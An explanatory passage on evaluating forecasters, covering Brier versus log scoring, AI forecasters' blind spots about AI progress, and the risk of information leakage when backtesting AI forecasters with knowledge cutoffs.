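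Good Judgment's best example shows why the choice of score matters. Before the US Federal Reserve's meeting in September 2025, its superforecasters gave a 100% chance of an interest-rate cut, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s. They were right and received a perfect Brier score. Under the log score, a single wrong forecast at 100% would have brought an infinite penalty, which no later forecasts could offset.

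AI forecasters may also share people's blind spots about AI. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't help much, because the forecaster just raises all its estimates without working out what fast progress would lead to.

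Developers can limit an AI forecaster's knowledge to a past date, which they can't do with a person, and ask it about events since then. This could test ten-year forecasts without a ten-year wait. But *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that later information often leaks into such tests. Leaks would be especially misleading for very small probabilities, since a system that knows a disaster didn't happen can safely give it a one-in-a-billion chance. Even without leaks, every system limited to what was known in 1990 would be forecasting the same decade, so testing more systems wouldn't add outcomes to score forecasts against.
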